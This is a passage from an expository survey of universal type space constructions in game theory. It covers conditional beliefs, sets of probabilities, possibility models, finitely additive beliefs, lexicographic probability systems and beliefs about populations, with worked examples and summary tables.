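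The outcome therefore depends on which beliefs one admits, not on how one writes down a hierarchy. *Type space on a purely measurable parameter space* (Pintér, 2005) constructs a universal type space without a topology on S by making assumptions about the beliefs instead. If compact sets, or an abstract substitute for them, approximate the beliefs of every order from inside, the extension step works again. Most applications need no extra assumption because their S is a standard Borel space, on which every probability measure already has this property.

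### Why there is no universal topological type space

Pintér (2010), in *The non-existence of a universal topological type space*, proves that the class of topological type spaces contains no universal member. This seems to conflict with the original theorem of Mertens and Zamir, whose space Y is terminal among compact models with continuous belief maps.

As De Vito explains, the two results concern different classes of models. Mertens and Zamir always use the weak topology on beliefs. Pintér allows any topology that generates the usual events, those of the form "the probability of E is at least p". Maps between models must be continuous, so a universal space in this larger class would need continuous maps into it from models with very different topologies.

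The weaker the topology on a model, the harder it is for maps out of it to be continuous. A universal space would therefore need a topology on beliefs at least as weak as that of any other model, and in general there is no weakest topology that generates the right events. This is true even for first-order beliefs over S = {0, 1}, where each belief is a number between 0 and 1, the probability of state 1. In one topology, the open sets are the empty set, the whole space, and the sets of all numbers below some bound. Another uses the numbers above some bound instead. Both generate all the usual events. But the only sets open in both are the empty set and the whole space, so a topology at least as weak as both cannot generate an event such as "the probability is at least 1/2".

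Pintér's conclusion that the topological setting is the wrong one for Harsanyi's approach goes too far, because the result is about continuity and does not identify any missing beliefs. If S is a compact metric space and the maps need only be measurable, the space that Mertens and Zamir built is still terminal among all type structures over S.

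## Other kinds of belief: which construction carries over

Economists also study players whose beliefs are not single probability measures. A player may have a separate belief for each thing she might learn, a set of probability measures, or only a set of cases she considers possible. We can define hierarchies and coherency for all of these players. Whether their hierarchies are types depends on whether the two facts behind Brandenburger and Dekel's proofs still hold: a coherent hierarchy extends to exactly one complete belief, and a player who is certain of each of countably many events is certain that they all occur.

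### Conditional beliefs

In a game with several moves, a player may observe something to which she gave probability zero. Suppose Ann is certain that a painting is by a master, and a laboratory then shows that it is not. Bayes' rule would require her to divide by zero, so her initial belief doesn't determine what she thinks next. Battigalli and Siniscalchi (1999), in *Hierarchies of Conditional Beliefs and Interactive Epistemology in Dynamic Games*, therefore give each player a belief for every hypothesis in a countable collection of events about S. These beliefs form a conditional probability system if μ(B|B) = 1 for every hypothesis B and

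μ(A|B) × μ(B|C) = μ(A|C) whenever A ⊆ B ⊆ C, for all hypotheses B and C and every event A.

This condition, the chain rule, is Bayes' rule written without division. If Ann initially gives the master probability 0.5, a pupil 0.3 and a forger 0.2, she must give the pupil 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 once she rules out the master. If she was initially certain of the master, both sides of the equation are zero, and she may have any belief about the other two.

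Battigalli and Siniscalchi work top-down. A hierarchy is coherent if, under each hypothesis, every belief has the preceding one as its marginal. Kolmogorov's theorem then gives a single measure covering all orders for each hypothesis, but together these measures must satisfy the chain rule. They satisfy it for events about finitely many orders because the beliefs at each order do. By countable additivity, the rule also holds for limits of increasing or decreasing sequences of such events, and taking these limits repeatedly yields every event about complete hierarchies.

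To be in H_2, Ann must be certain under every hypothesis that Bob is coherent, and similarly for H_3 and the later sets. Each conditional measure is countably additive, so the second half of the proof still works. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that the certainty requirement cannot contradict any hypothesis. The hypotheses concern only S, so Ann never learns from one that Bob is incoherent.

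Given the hypothesis that Bob has left the dollar on the table, Ann can still be certain that he is coherent, but not that he is rational and wants money. Battigalli and Siniscalchi therefore let the economist choose the histories after which players are certain of each other's rationality, and use an elimination procedure to find the strategies that remain.

Their construction assumes that each hypothesis is both open and closed, as every event is when S is finite. Without this assumption, a limit of conditional probability systems may violate the chain rule. Suppose Bob's cost is between 0 and 1, and Ann might learn that it is at most 1/2. She is initially certain that it is 1/2 + 1/n, but if she learned that it is at most 1/2, she would be certain that it is 0. The chain rule allows this because she initially gave the hypothesis probability zero. As n grows, her initial belief converges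 to certainty that the cost is exactly 1/2. In the limit, learning that the cost is at most 1/2 should not change her belief, but she would still become certain that it is 0.

De Vito's 2023 paper on complete conditional type structures removes the assumption. One can add open sets to the topology so that all the hypotheses become both open and closed, without changing the events. The space of conditional probability systems may no longer be Polish, but if S is Polish, it is still a one-to-one continuous image of a Polish space. All probability measures on such a space are Radon, which is enough for the extension theorem.

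De Vito builds the hierarchies level by level, and this bottom-up construction needs more care than before. If we extend each of Ann's beliefs about the painting separately, we could make Bob certain of the true painter in her initial belief, but certain that the forger painted it, whoever actually did, in her belief under the hypothesis "not the master". Both extensions have the right marginals. But Ann initially gives 0.3 to "the pupil painted it, and Bob is certain of that", so by the chain rule she must give it 0.6 under the hypothesis, and the separate extension gives it 0.

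Applying Mertens and Zamir's lemma to one hypothesis at a time could produce such a mismatch. Heifetz's explicit map avoids it by moving the probabilities under every hypothesis in the same way. Similarly, De Vito could not reuse Friedenberg's proof about complete structures because it extends measures one at a time.

De Vito calls Battigalli and Siniscalchi's approach "top-down" and states that it and the level-by-level approach give homeomorphic spaces. In De Vito's view, the top-down approach is more explicit about what the players commonly believe, while the level-by-level approach makes it easier to state that a type structure contains all beliefs up to a given order.

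Battigalli and Siniscalchi also conjectured that a universal space exists without any topology. Guarino proved this by collecting the hierarchies of all existing types, as Heifetz and Samet had done for ordinary beliefs. Each hierarchy inherits its complete conditional beliefs from a type, so the chain rule holds. To prove completeness, Guarino adds conditional statements such as "given this information, player j assigns that formula probability at least 0.7" to Meier's infinitary logic. This proof requires a countable set of hypotheses, but collecting the hierarchies does not.

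### Sets of probabilities and sets of possibilities

Suppose that in the signal example Ann knows only that the accuracy of Bob's signal is between 0.6 and 0.8, and assigns no probabilities to the values in that range. We can describe her second-order belief as a set of measures, one for each possible accuracy. Ahn (2007), in *Hierarchies of ambiguous beliefs*, builds a universal space for players like Ann, whose belief at every order is a compact set of measures.

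The natural form of coherency requires the marginals of the measures at one order to be exactly the measures at the preceding order. In the example, every second-order measure gives state 1 probability 1/2, so Ann's first-order set must contain only that belief. If it contained every probability from 0.4 to 0.6, only one of them would be a marginal of a measure in her second-order set.

A coherent sequence of sets M_1, M_2, M_3, … extends to the set M of all measures on the infinite product whose marginals all lie in these sets. Kolmogorov's theorem gives a measure for each coherent sequence of members, and compactness ensures that every member of every M_n belongs to such a sequence. The set M is compact, and no other compact set has the same marginals. If a compact set L has the same marginals as M, then for any measure in M and any order, some measure in L has the same marginals up to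 that order. Each measure in M is therefore a limit of measures in L, and so belongs to L.

Ann is certain of an event if every measure in her set gives it probability one. If she is certain of each of countably many events, she is also certain of their intersection, because this holds for each measure. In Ahn's construction, as in Brandenburger and Dekel's, common knowledge of coherency closes the model. Each of Ahn's types corresponds to a compact set of beliefs about, among other things, the other players' types. The space contains both the ordinary universal type space, in which each player has one measure, and a universal space of possibility models.

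In a possibility model, a player's belief is the set of points she considers possible, with no probabilities attached, and she is certain of an event if it contains the whole set. Ann's first-order belief in the original signal example becomes {0, 1}. Bob also considers both states possible, whichever signal he sees, so her second-order belief contains only two points: each state paired with Bob's belief {0, 1}. Coherency means that deleting the last coordinate from the points at one order gives exactly the set at the preceding order. For compact sets, the extension argument for sets of measures also works with points in place of measures. A player who is certain of each of several events is also certain of their intersection, because each event contains her whole belief set.

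Mariotti, Meier and Piccione built a universal space of this kind top-down, assuming that S is compact. In the 2010 thesis, De Vito attributes this assumption to the worry that the intersection of the sets H_k might otherwise be empty. But the earlier single-state example shows that the intersection is nonempty even if S is not compact. A player who considers only state s possible, considers it possible only that the other player does the same, and so on, passes every test. De Vito also announces in the thesis a universal and complete possibility structure for any space of basic uncertainty.

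### When finite orders leave a belief open

Compactness of the players' own possibility sets is harder to do without. In the mail game, let b_n be Bob's type after his computer has sent n messages, and let b* be the type for whom it is commonly certain that the state is 1. As n grows, b_n agrees with b* up to higher and higher orders, even if we keep only what each type considers possible.

Two versions of Ann are both certain that the state is 1. The first considers b_1, b_2, b_3, … possible, and the second also considers b* possible. At any finite order, b* looks the same as b_n for all large n, so both versions have the same possibility set at that order. But only the first is certain that Bob is not b*. Only the second version's possibility set is compact, so a compact possibility model excludes the first.

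To admit both, we need a further order of belief, about Bob's complete hierarchy. Bob can then have beliefs of that order too, and two players may agree on all of these orders and differ only at a later one. Heifetz and Samet proved that for knowledge, which unlike certainty must be true, this process has no general end. Guarino describes their result as showing that there is no universal knowledge structure, in the sense of one where beliefs up to some fixed order determine all later ones. Neither the bottom-up nor the top-down construction can work in such a setting, since both stop after the finite orders.

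Finitely additive probabilities raise the same difficulty. Suppose Ann is certain that the state is 1 and that Bob's type is one of b_1, b_2, b_3, …, but gives each of these types probability zero. Any event about the state and finitely many of Bob's orders either holds for all but finitely many of these types or fails for all but finitely many. Ann gives it probability one in the first case and zero in the second. A player who is certain that Bob is b* gives the same probabilities as Ann does at every finite order.

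The two players have the same hierarchy but should not always act the same way. None of the types b_1, b_2, b_3, … invests, so this Ann should not invest either. A player who is certain that Bob is b* can expect him to invest, so she can invest too. Countable additivity rules out this Ann's belief and guarantees that any two measures with the same finite-order probabilities are equal on all the events those orders generate. Without it, the extension to a complete belief is not unique.

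Meier's *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* shows that there is a universal space among type spaces whose events are closed under combinations of fewer sets than an infinite bound fixed in advance. There is none if every subset of a space must count as an event, which Meier proves by adapting an example about knowledge from Heifetz and Samet. A belief-preserving map cannot merge types that differ in some order of belief, finite or infinite, and without a bound, for any proposed universal space there is another with too many distinguishable types to fit into it.

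The same remedy helps with qualitative beliefs. Fukuda constructed universal spaces for them by specifying in advance how far the players can reason, including how many events they can combine.

### Ranked lists of probabilities

Ann may be certain that Bob will play L and still want to guard against R. Suppose her actions U and D are equally good against L, but U is better against R. A single probability measure that gives R probability zero provides no reason to prefer U. A lexicographic probability system is a finite list of measures, or "theories", that she consults in order. Her main theory is that Bob will play L. U and D tie under that theory, so she turns to a backup theory that he will play R, and chooses U.

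Lee (2013) shows in *Conditional Beliefs and Higher-Order Preferences* that the answer for such players depends on the definition of coherency. The simplest definition compares the lists entry by entry, so all the lists in a coherent hierarchy have the same length, and Kolmogorov's theorem extends each entry separately. Lee attributes this direct adaptation of Brandenburger and Dekel's method to Catonini.

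But different lists can represent the same preferences. Repeating a theory never breaks a tie, so the list (ν, ν) leads to the same choices as ν alone. Suppose Ann's main theory is that Bob will play L and has belief ρ, and her backup theory is that he will play L and has a different belief ρ′. Her beliefs about his action then form the list (L, L). Under entry-by-entry coherency, an analyst who knows that her first-order list is (L) could rule out this second-order belief, even though (L) and (L, L) lead to the same choices.

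Lee therefore chooses one shortest list for each preference. A hierarchy is coherent if taking marginals of each list and shortening the result gives the preceding list. The lists can now get longer from one order to the next, as in this hierarchy of Ann's.

| Order | Main theory | Next theory | Last theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob plays L | | |
| 2 | Bob plays L and is certain that Ann plays U | Bob plays L and is certain that Ann plays D | |
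| 3 | Bob plays L, is certain that Ann plays U, and is certain that she is certain he plays L | Bob plays L, is certain that Ann plays U, and is certain that she is certain he plays R | Bob plays L, is certain that Ann plays D, and is certain that she is certain he plays L |

If we drop Bob's second-order beliefs from the last row, its first two theories become the same. Deleting the repetition leaves the row above, so the orders are coherent. The pattern can continue forever, with n different theories at order n. No finite list over Bob's actions and complete hierarchies can produce this hierarchy, because a list with N theories cannot produce N + 1 different ones at order N + 1. An infinite list would not work either, because each theory would come after infinitely many others and Ann would never reach it.

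The extension step therefore fails even when the action sets are finite. In Heifetz and Samet's counterexample, it failed for lack of compact sets. Here it fails because the length of the list has no bound, even though each order has a valid belief.

If being certain of an event means that every theory on the list gives it probability one, then a player who is certain of each of countably many events is still certain of their intersection. Lee can therefore build a universal space in two stages. The first imposes coherency level by level. The second keeps the hierarchies that come from a list, then those in which the player is also certain that the other player's hierarchy comes from a list, and so on. These successive sets resemble Heifetz and Samet's sets G_k, but they are all events, so the process is complete after countably many steps. The resulting space contains the hierarchy of every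 type in any type structure with such lists.

Some work on lexicographic beliefs requires the theories on a list to be concentrated on disjoint events, so that each theory can be read as a belief conditional on its own event. Lee finds that with this requirement the canonical space has fewer hierarchies but the same finite-order preferences, because two theories that overlap at one order can always be separated at a later order by assigning Bob different beliefs. One therefore can't tell from any finite number of orders whether the complete theories are disjoint.

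The hierarchies that are not types help explain iterated admissibility, the repeated elimination of weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler proposed a lexicographic counterpart of common belief in rationality to explain it, but proved that, except in trivial games, no type satisfies this condition in a complete structure with disjoint theories and continuous belief maps. Lee formulates a similar condition directly for hierarchies and proves that it characterises iterated admissibility, using hierarchies that cannot be types.

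### Beliefs about a population

*Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* uses the top-down construction and gives Ann joint beliefs about the state and the population's distribution of beliefs.

Suppose everyone except Ann sees a signal that is correct with probability 0.8. If the signals are independent, 80 percent of these people will see a correct signal. Ann's second-order belief then has two points, each with probability 1/2. In the first, the state is 1, and 80 percent of the others assign probability 0.8 to state 1 while the remaining 20 percent assign it 0.2. In the second, the state is 0 and the two percentages are swapped. If the others all see the same signal, Ann's second-order belief has four points, one for each combination of state and signal.

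| | Everyone is at 0.8 | Everyone is at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| State 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Her belief about the state and one randomly chosen person is the same in both cases, but her belief about the population differs. The difference matters if she wants to invest only when most others do. But the model cannot represent how the opinions of two particular people are correlated, because it contains no named individuals.

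This also makes beliefs about oneself unnecessary. A single person's beliefs don't affect the distribution, so the paper needs no counterpart to Mertens and Zamir's condition (b), even though its players have beliefs about complete states of the world. People with the same observable characteristics may have different beliefs. Because the distribution of characteristics is fixed, probability cannot escape to infinity along that coordinate, so the canonical space is compact whenever S is, even if the space of characteristics is not.

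| Kind of belief | Order of construction | Extra assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional: Battigalli and Siniscalchi | Top-down | S Polish; countably many hypotheses, each open and closed | Universal and complete space |
| Conditional: De Vito | Bottom-up | S a metrizable continuous image of a Polish space; countably many Borel hypotheses | Universal and complete space |
| Conditional: Guarino | Collects the hierarchies of existing types | No topology; countably many hypotheses for the completeness proof | Universal and complete space |
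| Sets of measures: Ahn | Top-down | Compact sets at every order | Universal space |
| Possibility sets: Mariotti, Meier and Piccione | Top-down | S compact | Universal space |
| Knowledge without a bound on reasoning | Neither order suffices | None | No order of knowledge determines all later ones |
| Finitely additive: Meier | Neither order suffices | A fixed bound on how many events can be combined | Universal space; none if all subsets must be events |
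| Ranked lists: Lee | Coherency bottom-up, then removal of hierarchies without a list | Standard Borel action sets; shortest lists | Contains every type's hierarchy, but some coherent hierarchies are not types |
| Beliefs about a population: *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* | Top-down | S and characteristics Polish; fixed distribution of characteristics | Canonical space, compact if S is |
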